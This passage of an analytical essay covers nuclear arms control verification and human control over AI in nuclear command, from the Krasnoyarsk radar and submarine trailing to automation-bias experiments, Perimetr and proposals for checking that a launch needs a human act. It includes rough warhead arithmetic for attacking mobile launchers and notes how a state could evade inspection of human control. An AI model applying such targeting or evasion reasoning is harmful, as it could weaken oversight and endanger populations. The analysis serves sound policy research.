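The United States took about four years to discover the radar and another six to get a promise to remove it. This delay was tolerable because the radar was so slow to build. When work stopped in 1987, some eight years after it began, the station had never operated. Detection met Nitze's standard for effective verification because it came well before the Soviet Union could benefit from the violation. The radar was also enormous (Shevardnadze compared it to an Egyptian pyramid) and immobile. Analysts could measure its distance from the border and see which way it faced.

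These facts were less open to political judgement than the seismic evidence in the test-ban talks. Paul Warnke, who had been President Carter's chief arms control negotiator, told Congress that the radar was a violation. Krepon lists other prominent supporters of arms control who rejected the Soviet explanation in print, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan. Critics of arms control agreed that the radar was a violation but took a much darker view of its purpose.

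| Suggested purpose | Who suggested it | Would the treaty allow it at Krasnoyarsk? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects in space | Soviet government, in public, until 1989 | Yes |
| Warning of missile attack | Katayev in private in 1986; Shevardnadze in 1989 | No: the radar was inland and faced inward |
| Directing a missile defence | American officials and critics of arms control | No: it was outside the permitted areas |

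The photographs could not show which purpose the Soviet leaders intended, because the radar could have served all three to some degree. Krepon's account supports the second explanation. He also notes that an enemy could quickly destroy such large radars in a war, which makes the third less convincing. The American statement of 1988 put more weight on capability than on motive, describing Krasnoyarsk as part of a network with "inherent potential" to assess an attack in support of missile defence.

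Shevardnadze said that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth about the station, and implied that the military had misled civilians. But Katayev's note shows that an official close to the leadership had the essential facts almost three years before the confession. Embarrassment and bargaining may have delayed the confession as much as ignorance did.

The rule on location and direction is the useful part of the precedent for anyone drafting a limit on surveillance, because it let the United States prove a violation without proving intention. The Soviet Union based its excuse on the space-tracking exception, which did depend on purpose. A treaty that allowed satellites for verification but banned them for targeting would depend almost entirely on purpose. A state could also change what its software looks for without building anything a satellite could photograph.

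The radar rules lasted until the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, after President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The rules protected deterrence indirectly, by helping to ensure that missiles that survived an attack could still reach their targets. They did nothing to stop an attacker from finding those missiles beforehand.

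### Rules for close encounters

Other agreements regulated how forces behaved when they met. On 25 May 1972, the day before the ABM Treaty, the American and Soviet governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. Their warships had been shadowing each other, sometimes close enough to collide, and their aircraft had been flying low over ships. The agreement required ships watching other ships to stay far enough away to avoid a collision and not to hinder or endanger them by manoeuvring. It banned simulated attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. The two navies also met every year to review incidents.

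The agreement allowed the navies to keep watching each other. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans preferred a general duty of care, which let a captain stay close if the sea and traffic made it safe. Both navies could easily check compliance because the crew of an endangered ship had seen what happened and often had photographs.

In June 1989 the two countries signed a second agreement, on preventing dangerous military activities. It covered forces that strayed into the other side's territory and lasers that could injure people or damage equipment. The two sides could also agree on special caution areas, where forces near each other would take extra care. The agreement also covered interference with command and control networks when the interference could harm people or equipment. Of these rules, this one came closest to protecting NC3, but it applied in peacetime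 and did not prevent either side from studying the other's networks.

Neither agreement solved the problem of submarines following each other under water. On 11 February 1992, the American attack submarine *Baton Rouge* collided with a Russian attack submarine in the Barents Sea, near the main bases of Russia's Northern Fleet. Russia said the collision happened inside its territorial waters and the United States said it happened outside them, partly because the two governments disagreed about where those waters began.

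In the second collision, on 20 March 1993, the American attack submarine *Grayling* struck the *Novomoskovsk*, an SSBN in Russia's second-strike force, while apparently following it in the same sea. Both submarines returned to port. At a summit in Vancouver two weeks later, President Clinton told President Yeltsin that he regretted the collision and promised an investigation. The two governments discussed how to avoid another accident, but they published no agreement on how closely one submarine could follow another. They also adopted none of the proposals for submarine sanctuaries, areas that hunting submarines would stay out of.

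A distance rule is much harder to apply under water. On the surface, a captain can see the other ship and both sides can record how close it came, but an SSBN's crew may never know that another submarine is behind them. If they do know, a complaint would reveal how well their sonar works, and the other navy would have to disclose its submarine's position to answer. Collisions became public because the damage was hard to hide, but they cannot show how often submarines followed each other without colliding.

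The conduct agreements also aimed only to prevent an accident from starting a fight, which is a more modest goal than a limit on surveillance would have. A submarine that trails an SSBN from a safe distance for weeks is less likely to collide with it, but is still in a position to sink it at the start of a war.

### After New START

New START, the successor to START I, gave the United States and Russia detailed information about each other's forces. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* describes a system in which every long-range missile had an identifier, and each side notified the other whenever it put a missile into a launcher or took one out. Russia had already suspended its participation when the treaty expired in February 2026. The expiry also ended the treaty's promises not to interfere with national technical means or hide weapons from them, so satellites that count strategic weapons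 lost a legal protection just as they became more important.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes to rebuild part of the system without sending inspectors to missile bases. Under the proposed method, called "Cooperative Technical Means", satellites would do the checking and the inspected state would make its weapons easier to see. The proposal would keep New START's main limits, resume data exchanges and restore the promise not to interfere with satellites. It could take the form of a treaty or an informal arrangement.

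States would time their cooperation to satellite passes. A state might open its silo doors to show whether there were missiles inside, or uncover the top of a missile so that the satellite could count the re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Satellite images could not distinguish real warheads from dummies, but the count would set an upper limit. AI could help to detect, classify and count bombers, and radar images could reveal unusual traffic around storage sites. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that some uncertainty would remain, but expects an agreement verified this way to be easier to negotiate than one with inspectors.

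This proposal relies on more surveillance for verification, and some of it would help an attacker. It suggests putting satellite-readable markings on mobile launchers. START I also used numbers to identify individual missiles, but inspectors read them at close range. A marking visible from orbit could let a rival recognise a launcher after a gap in coverage. Crews could cover the marking when they left the garrison, much as START I let them hide in deployment areas, but the agreement would have to permit this.

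Displays create a newer problem, because each one would supply labelled pictures of real launchers, which developers of detection software lack. A photograph of a launcher beside its garage was useful mainly for counting in 1991, but today it could also help train software to find launchers elsewhere. How much this would help is uncertain, since a launcher on display looks different from one under netting in a forest. A rival could also photograph launchers at parades and exercises without any treaty.

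Monitoring of storage sites would matter most for states that keep warheads away from their launchers. Unusual traffic at a depot might show that a state was breaking a limit on deployed weapons. In a crisis, the same traffic might show that warheads were on their way to the launchers, and where an attacker could intercept them. START I addressed this danger by letting a state suspend displays and inspections when it feared for its forces. Suspension works less well against satellite monitoring, because the state can close its silo doors and garage roofs but cannot switch off a rival's cameras.

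The Federation of American Scientists hopes that an informal version might attract other nuclear states, including China, India and Pakistan. But the system was designed for two countries with thousands of warheads each, and Perry World House doubts that the superpower model can be adapted even to three nuclear peers. Displaying 20 launchers would expose a small part of Russia's mobile force, but half the force of a state with only 40.

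## Human control of nuclear use and the dangers it reduces

None of these treaties dealt with how a state decides to launch its own nuclear weapons. That question now dominates diplomacy on AI and nuclear forces, though governments mean different things by human control.

### Four terms and five stages

A human is "in the loop" if a process waits for that person to act, and "on the loop" if it continues unless that person stops it. Only an on-the-loop system continues when the person is late or out of contact.

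Both terms describe a person's place in a procedure. Human judgement is what the person does there, which includes weighing the evidence and being willing to disagree with the machine. Human control is broader, because it requires that the people responsible have the authority, information, time and technical means to change the outcome. These are working definitions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by its director, Daryl Kimball, points out that there are no agreed ones.

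In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe a Cold War incident that shows why the distinctions matter. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a computer error and did not pass the warning on. Having a human in the loop helped because Petrov used his judgement, which an officer who forwarded every alarm would not have done.

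The stage of the process that people control also matters. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists the five functions into which US doctrine divides nuclear command: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Warning is part of situation monitoring, and targeting draws on both monitoring and planning. Advice and the decision itself fall under decision-making, and execution is force direction. Public pledges hardly address force management, which covers the deployment and maintenance of weapons, even though an order to send launchers out of their garrisons can alarm a rival.

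| Stage | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human judgement | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | An officer must confirm an alarm before leaders receive it | Leaders receive the alarm unless an officer stops it | The officer compares the alarm with other evidence | The officer has time and separate sensors to check it |
| Targeting | An analyst must approve each target | Software updates the list and an analyst can delete entries | The analyst studies the images behind each entry | Commanders decide what the software looks for and can withdraw any target |
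| Advice | Staff must approve options before the leader sees them | Software sends options unless staff withdraw them | Advisers consider options that the software left out | The leader can get advice that does not depend on the software |
| Decision | Nothing happens without the leader's order | The launch goes ahead unless the leader cancels it | The leader considers whether to use nuclear weapons at all | The leader has a real alternative, including waiting |
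| Execution | Crews must act to fire the weapons | Weapons fire unless crews intervene | Crews question an order that makes no sense | Leaders can halt the process until the moment of launch |

A state can keep a person in the loop at one stage and not at others. A president with sole authority to order a launch may still base the decision on a warning that no person has checked. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, thinks such indirect influence is harder to control than automated launch. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they receive, and wants US officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

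Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. A year later, Kimball described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate AI tools into nuclear command and control. The accounts may differ because the situation changed during that year, or because the two writers have different ideas of what counts as part of the system.

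### What governments have promised

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France promised in a joint paper the same year to maintain "human control and involvement" for such actions. Shanahan notes that the joint paper does not mention AI. Because the promises cover actions that inform a decision, they could extend to warning and intelligence, but each government can decide for itself which actions are "critical".

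The American government had trouble getting this language into a wider agreement. According to Shanahan, a draft of its declaration on responsible military AI included the promise as a best practice, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Similar wording appeared in the Blueprint for Action, which about 60 states endorsed in September 2024 after a summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China did not endorse it.

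Two months later, China did accept a narrower commitment. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement was not binding and did not cover the warning, targeting and advice that come before the decision.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico proposed, is broader. It demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems whether or not they use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other states voluntarily how they carry them out. The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

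A committee of the Assembly approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour. China did not oppose the text in committee, so it presumably abstained there.

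Britain, France and the United States voted against a text that cites their own promises of human control. They may have objected to its scope or its language on disarmament rather than to the principle. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation also criticised a companion resolution, on military AI in general, as a step towards centralised global control of the technology. Only five states opposed that resolution, including the United States and Russia but not Britain or France.

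Schwartz and Horowitz point out that Russia has also made no public pledge to keep human control over nuclear weapons. Other governments therefore lack even a statement they could hold Moscow to, though this does not show that Russia plans to automate a launch.

The latest commitment between the United States and China is less clear. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the results in an interview the next day. He gave two versions of what the presidents agreed, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

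The second version would exclude smaller operations, and Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in either version. "Involved" is a weaker word than "control", since someone who relays an order is involved in it without controlling it. According to China's state news agency, Xinhua, Xi said at the meeting that the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, edited by Xiong for Guangming Online, 2026). Xinhua's account is compatible with the American one, but it does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them, so only the American account describes a military commitment.

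| Statement | Warning, targeting and advice | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review and joint paper (2022), REAIM Blueprint (2024) | Covered where "critical" | Covered | Covered where "critical" |
| Biden and Xi (2024) | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| UN General Assembly (2025) | Covered within NC3 | Covered | Covered |
| Trump and Xi, in Bessent's account (2026) | Unclear | Human involvement in major military operations | Unclear |

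States without nuclear weapons continue to press for further commitments. At a conference in December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their nuclear weapons under human control, the Mexican newspaper Periódico Zócalo reported in *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). No nuclear power attended.

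### Why human control might stabilise deterrence

The first argument for human control is that machines make mistakes. A sensor can mistake something harmless for a missile, a program can fail, and an intruder can feed either of them false data. Machine learning adds a difficulty because it needs examples, and there is almost no data on nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz also note that such systems are opaque, so their designers may find errors harder to predict than in a program with fixed rules.

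The argument assumes that people will catch many of these mistakes. Suppose that a warning system produces one false alarm a year that would lead to a launch if nobody intervened. An officer who catches 99 per cent of false alarms reduces the chance of a mistaken launch over ten years from near certainty to about 10 per cent. If automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, lowers the officer's success rate to 90 per cent, the ten-year chance rises to about 65 per cent. A second officer with the same success rate would bring it back to about 10 per cent, but only if the two made unrelated mistakes. If both looked at the same misleading display, the second would add little. These figures are invented, but they show that the risk depends heavily on how well people judge the alarms.

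People also need enough time to check a warning. A submarine-launched missile might arrive in ten minutes, and leaders would have to use part of that time to communicate and decide. Computers can act much faster. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could undo a nuclear launch.

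If people catch mistakes in time, each side has less reason to fear an accidental attack. In the earlier model, human checks help prevent a faulty sensor from leading State B to overestimate p, the chance that State A is about to attack. They also make A less likely to attack by mistake, but B gains the full benefit only if it believes that A's checks are real.

These assumptions are reasonable, and together they make a good case for human control. But they concern how often a state launches because of a mistake, not how much its rival would lose in a deliberate attack.

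### A strike that obeys the rule

Suppose State A can now track all 40 of State B's mobile launchers. A's analysts check every target, its advisers present several options, and its president considers them for a week before personally ordering a strike. The crews confirm the order is genuine and fire. The strike destroys B's second-strike force even though A has kept every promise in the table above.

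Even before any strike, B has more reason to fire first once it knows that its launchers are exposed. B's leaders could make that decision without AI and order the launch themselves, so human control on both sides would not prevent the war. Shanahan, who strongly supports human control of launch decisions, describes AI-enabled tracking of launchers and submarines as especially destabilising for the same reason. In Shanahan's view, tracking creates this danger and automated launch would make it worse.

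Human control has a real and possibly large benefit because presidents hesitate. They may doubt the intelligence, fear retaliation or find the killing intolerable, whereas a machine ordered to strike whenever the odds are good enough would feel none of this. But B cannot observe a foreign president's hesitation, and the next president might hesitate less, especially if war already seemed certain.

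Human control can keep a false alarm from becoming a launch order, prevent a malfunction or an intruder from firing a weapon, and stop two automated systems from reacting to each other faster than their governments can follow. Kimball suggests adding automated "firebreaks" to command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A rule that requires human control only over the final decision does less, because a leader may follow every procedure and still act on a false picture of events. No rule on human control protects launchers and submarines from a rival that has found them and decides to attack.

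### When human review slows an attack

One possible exception is a requirement that people confirm each target shortly before a strike. This could add to the time late, which is the time between the last fix on the target and the weapon's arrival. If the review raised the time late from five minutes to 15, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could be up to 10 km from its last known position instead of 3.3 km. The area in which it might be would grow from about 35 to about 314 square km.

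Dividing each area by the area one warhead would destroy, with the 3 km lethal radius used earlier, gives a minimum of about 1.2 warheads per launcher before the delay and about 11 after it. For all 40 of B's launchers, the total rises from about 49 to about 444. The extra ten minutes could therefore turn a fairly small attack into one that uses more than a quarter of the deployed warheads that New START allowed each side.

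An attacker could avoid most of this delay by separating identification from tracking. An analyst could confirm that a vehicle was a launcher as it left its garrison, and software could then keep updating its position while the president made a decision, and perhaps while the weapon was in flight. Time late is measured from the last fix, so a review that ended before that fix would not add to it. The rule would slow the attack only if a person had to confirm the final position, and none of the pledges clearly requires this.

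Human review could also help the attacker by removing false targets. In the earlier example, a detector found 99 launchers but also flagged about 1,000 other vehicles. Attacking all of these vehicles after five minutes would take at least 1,350 warheads. If analysts took ten more minutes to remove every false target, the attacker would need about 1,100 warheads for the 99 real launchers, or about 250 fewer despite the delay.

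A more accurate detector changes the result. If it listed only ten false targets, an immediate attack would take about 135 warheads, and waiting for the analysts would raise the number to 1,100. The delay therefore protects launchers mainly when the attacker's software is accurate, which is when the attacker has the least reason to wait for people to check its results.

These figures assume that the analysts can examine every target at once. If 110 analysts had to check 1,100 vehicles at ten minutes each, they would need 100 minutes, and most launchers would be far away by then. An attacker could shorten the queue by hiring more analysts or by checking vehicles in peacetime.

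The delay would not protect silos, launchers still in their garrisons, or submarines in port. It would give little protection to a submarine on patrol at 10 km/h, which moves only 2.5 km in 15 minutes. Even on land, a government could honour a general promise of human control without accepting any rule strict enough to slow its targeting.

### Perimetr and automatic retaliation

A state that fears an attack on its leaders may want less human control, because its surviving missiles are useless if nobody is left to order a launch.

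The Soviet Union built a system called Perimetr, or "Dead Hand", to deal with this danger. Once someone activated it, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, which was taken to mean that the leaders were dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz say that Perimetr may still be active in some form.

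Perimetr automated the transfer of launch authority but left the launch itself to an official in a bunker. That official was in the loop but had little chance to exercise control in the broader sense. If the leadership was silent and sensors indicated a nuclear explosion, the official might have had nobody to ask and no other evidence to consult.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) describes the system's purpose as fundamentally defensive. The system could have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trust that their forces will retaliate without them can wait when a warning is ambiguous. In the model, this lowers L, B's loss if it waits and A attacks, so B has less reason to fire first.

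Automatic retaliation protects a state against the loss of its leaders only if some of its weapons survive. If A has destroyed all 40 launchers, no launcher is left to receive the order. A state with exposed launchers might therefore be tempted to set its system to launch on warning. The system would then lose the main safeguard in Perimetr's design, which was to wait for an actual explosion.

Perimetr's conditions could have been met without an enemy attack. An accidental nuclear explosion near the capital could have triggered all three kinds of sensor and cut the link to the leadership. Requiring several signs at once guards against a faulty sensor, but it helps less when one event produces them all.

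Schwartz and Horowitz cite the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States needs its own "dead hand" because newer weapons, including hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles, leave leaders less time to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz report that nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about automation, see substantial risk in removing people from decisions on nuclear use.

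### Automation as a threat

Schwartz and Horowitz are more concerned that a state could use automation to get its way in a crisis. A threat to start a nuclear war with another nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the state that made it. A leader could make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a computer, which would not factor in the consequences unless programmed to. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window, leaving the other to swerve or crash.

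They tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect such an attack. Both versions say that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order.

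| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the expected chance of Russian nuclear use | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | None; about 39% in both versions |
| Effect on support for crossing the red line | Down | No significant effect | Down about 9 percentage points |
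| Effect on the expected risk of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 percentage points | Up | No significant effect |

In the 2023 survey, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. Many people in both groups were willing to defy Putin, and support for military action was between 42 and 47 per cent. The 2024 public survey left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which reduced the difference between the two versions. Automation still made the threat more credible, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on people's willingness to back down.

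The politicians' answers are harder to explain. They did not think automation made a nuclear attack more likely, yet it made them less willing to risk one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. The politicians may also have thought voters would forgive them more easily for giving in to an unprecedented threat. The experiment did not test either explanation.

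The August 2026 article says that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, but only the 2023 survey found both effects. The experiments are still useful evidence because no government has ever made such a threat, which leaves no historical record to study. But answering a survey is very different from deciding in a real crisis, and 117 members of Parliament is a small sample. Few of them would take part in such a decision.

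The results are another reason for governments to want human control, since the rule would forbid a dangerous form of blackmail as well as reduce accidents. They also suggest why a government might refuse the rule or secretly break it. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that many leaders may be reluctant to switch on such a system because they dislike giving up personal control. A leader could instead pretend to have switched it on. The participants did not have to consider this possibility, because the scenario told them that intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, but a real government would have to find out for itself whether the computer was in charge.

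## Whether one state can check another's human control

A government that promises human control of its nuclear weapons is making at least four claims: a person must act before a launch, no software can bypass that person, both will remain true in a war, and the person will have enough time and information to judge. These claims get harder to check in that order, and the nuclear powers have not begun to discuss how to check any of them. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports no active talks among the major nuclear powers on implementing or enforcing human control.

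### From the launch crew to the leader's briefing

The easiest claim to check is that a launch needs a human act. According to Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), in every known case the leader's order passes down a human chain of command to the launchers. Inspectors could visit a launch crew, watch a drill and trace the wiring to confirm that a missile cannot fire until people turn their keys. Arms inspectors are used to handling physical evidence like this, but it would show only that someone acts. The *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), by the British non-profit group Article 36, gives the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on. A crew that fires on any order with valid codes would be in much the same position if a computer had sent the order.

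To rule out a hidden route by which a computer could issue a valid order, inspectors would have to trace the order back through the NC3 system. The American system has more than 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. If one of 200 components contained such a route, inspectors who examined 20 at random would have a 10 per cent chance of examining that component. They would have to examine 190 for a 95 per cent chance, and they would still have to recognise the route. Even a clean result might not stay valid for long. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann points out in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that a state could load a modified program soon after the inspectors left.

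Lin argues that a determined state could easily disguise the purpose of its code, and that limits on AI in nuclear command would therefore be "fundamentally unverifiable". This is too sweeping for human control, because the human step does not have to be software. A state could leave a gap in the firing circuit that only a physical key closes. Inspectors could check the gap without reading any code, though they would also have to make sure that no second circuit bypassed it. The gap is easiest to check when it is close to the missile, but the crew there know the least about the reasons for the order.

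A state's wartime arrangements for controlling nuclear weapons may differ from what inspectors see in peacetime. The Soviet Perimetr system, which could pass launch authority to an official in a bunker, did nothing until someone activated it. Inspectors who came while it was off would have found ordinary human control. To learn about wartime arrangements, inspectors would need to read the war plans and any standing orders that transfer authority, and they still could not be sure they had seen every order.

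The last claim concerns what people know when they decide. Lin imagines a fully automated chain from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader is in the loop but has only the machine's conclusion to go on. Lin also describes a false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. In Lin's view, an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for an attack, since the tape reproduced what the sensors would have shown in a real one. This assumes that the AI would have received its data from the computer running the tape. With a separate feed from the radars, it might have detected that they showed no attack.

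Inspectors would therefore want to know whether officers have a source of information that does not pass through the system they are checking. A diagram that answered this question would also tell a rival which links to cut. The other claims have similar costs:

| Claim | What inspectors would learn about NC3 | How soon the state could reverse the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| A person must act before launch | Launch procedures, and whom an attacker would have to kill or cut off | Days or weeks, if it has to rewire many launchers |
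| No software bypasses that person | The code, including flaws that an intruder could exploit | Minutes, by loading another version |
| This holds in war | War plans, successors and delegated authority | At once, by a new order |
| The person can judge | What the sensors miss, and how leaders reach decisions | At once, since a crisis can shorten the time available without any change to the system |

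The times are rough estimates with no real inspection behind them.

### Whether people question the machine

Inspectors with full access to a warning centre would still have to work out whether the officers were using their judgement or simply agreeing with the computer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this kind of deference among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. *International Studies Quarterly* published the study in 2024.

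The participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, which the survey described as either thoroughly tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

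People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With other factors held constant, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching answers after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

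Switching is a crude measure of bias, however, because some of the advice was right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

A follow-up study, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), separated good switches from bad ones. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. The study compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture.

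The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9 per cent. About half the advice was wrong, so the rates in rounds with wrong advice were roughly double, at about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This probably exaggerates their distrust. Judging by the number of rounds, the figure appears to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice.

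The cadets' result is encouraging because it suggests that officers can learn to question a machine, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military training made the difference. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent for the public, and they took the survey three years later.

A nuclear warning centre would also be a harder test. Participants in the experiments answered before they saw the advice, whereas an officer on duty may see the computer's assessment first. The experiments did not measure what happens when a system fails to raise an alarm and nobody notices. The advice was wrong half the time, while a good warning system is almost always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Officers may therefore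 find a rare mistake by a very good system especially hard to catch.

Test scores may not reveal whether AI recommendations have changed how people make decisions. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment outside the military, people who received AI recommendations changed how much evidence they required before deciding, while people without them kept a cautious standard. Performance did not differ, so an inspector who counted correct answers would have seen no difference between the groups.

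Disagreeing with the computer does not prove good judgement either. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Promises, reviews and exercises

Declarations are the easiest tool to use. They expose nothing about NC3, and they give a government's own officers, as well as its rivals, a standard to hold it to. If a state had ruled out automatic launch systems and a defector or a leak then revealed one, the discovery would show that the state had broken its declaration. The weakness of declarations is that a government planning to cheat would make the same one.

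Published law and doctrine are harder to fake, because a state has to train its forces to follow them and many people would notice a change. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US defence authorisation act for 2025 states that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. This requirement does not cover the warnings and advice that lead to the decision. A state can also issue secret orders that contradict its public doctrine.

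A country's own experts can examine nuclear systems that no foreign inspector could. In September 2026, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, called on every country with nuclear weapons to conduct fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and regular examination of whether an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use. In the past, reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may undermine all three assumptions.

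Such a review could examine questions the aircraft experiments left open. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on the system. Reviewers with security clearances could do this with real officers and real warning data. A rival, however, would learn only what the government chose to publish, and few governments would disclose that their officers had believed a false alarm. Two governments might be more willing to compare their test methods while keeping the results secret. Both could then make their systems safer, though neither would have proved anything to the other.

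Observed exercises would let foreigners watch people at work. Altmann recommends them for checking a ban on autonomous weapons, following European agreements under which states observed each other's conventional manoeuvres. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests the smaller step of revisiting how states notify each other of exercises with autonomous systems or with systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

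The most informative exercise would be to feed a false alarm into a warning centre without telling the officers on duty. Observers could time the officers' response and see which other sources they consulted. But to be 95 per cent confident that the officers catch at least 99 per cent of false alarms, observers would have to watch 299 independent tests without a single failure. Even for a standard of 90 per cent, they would need 29. The host could also assign its best officers to the exercise, and the observers would learn something from every test about how to deceive the officers.

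### Sealed records and signed software

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. They proposed checking after each attack by an armed drone or similar weapon that a person had ordered it. The control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and identity codes from physical keys carried by the operator and commander. A computer would then turn this record into a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered even one bit.

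A device called a "glass box", whose design is public, stores a hash of the command record and the time of the command. It also sends them to a second box on the weapon, which logs when the weapon fired. An international body collects the hashes, while the state keeps the records. If someone later questions an attack, the state hands over the record and inspectors recompute its hash. A match shows that nobody has changed the record, and the times show whether the command came before the shot.

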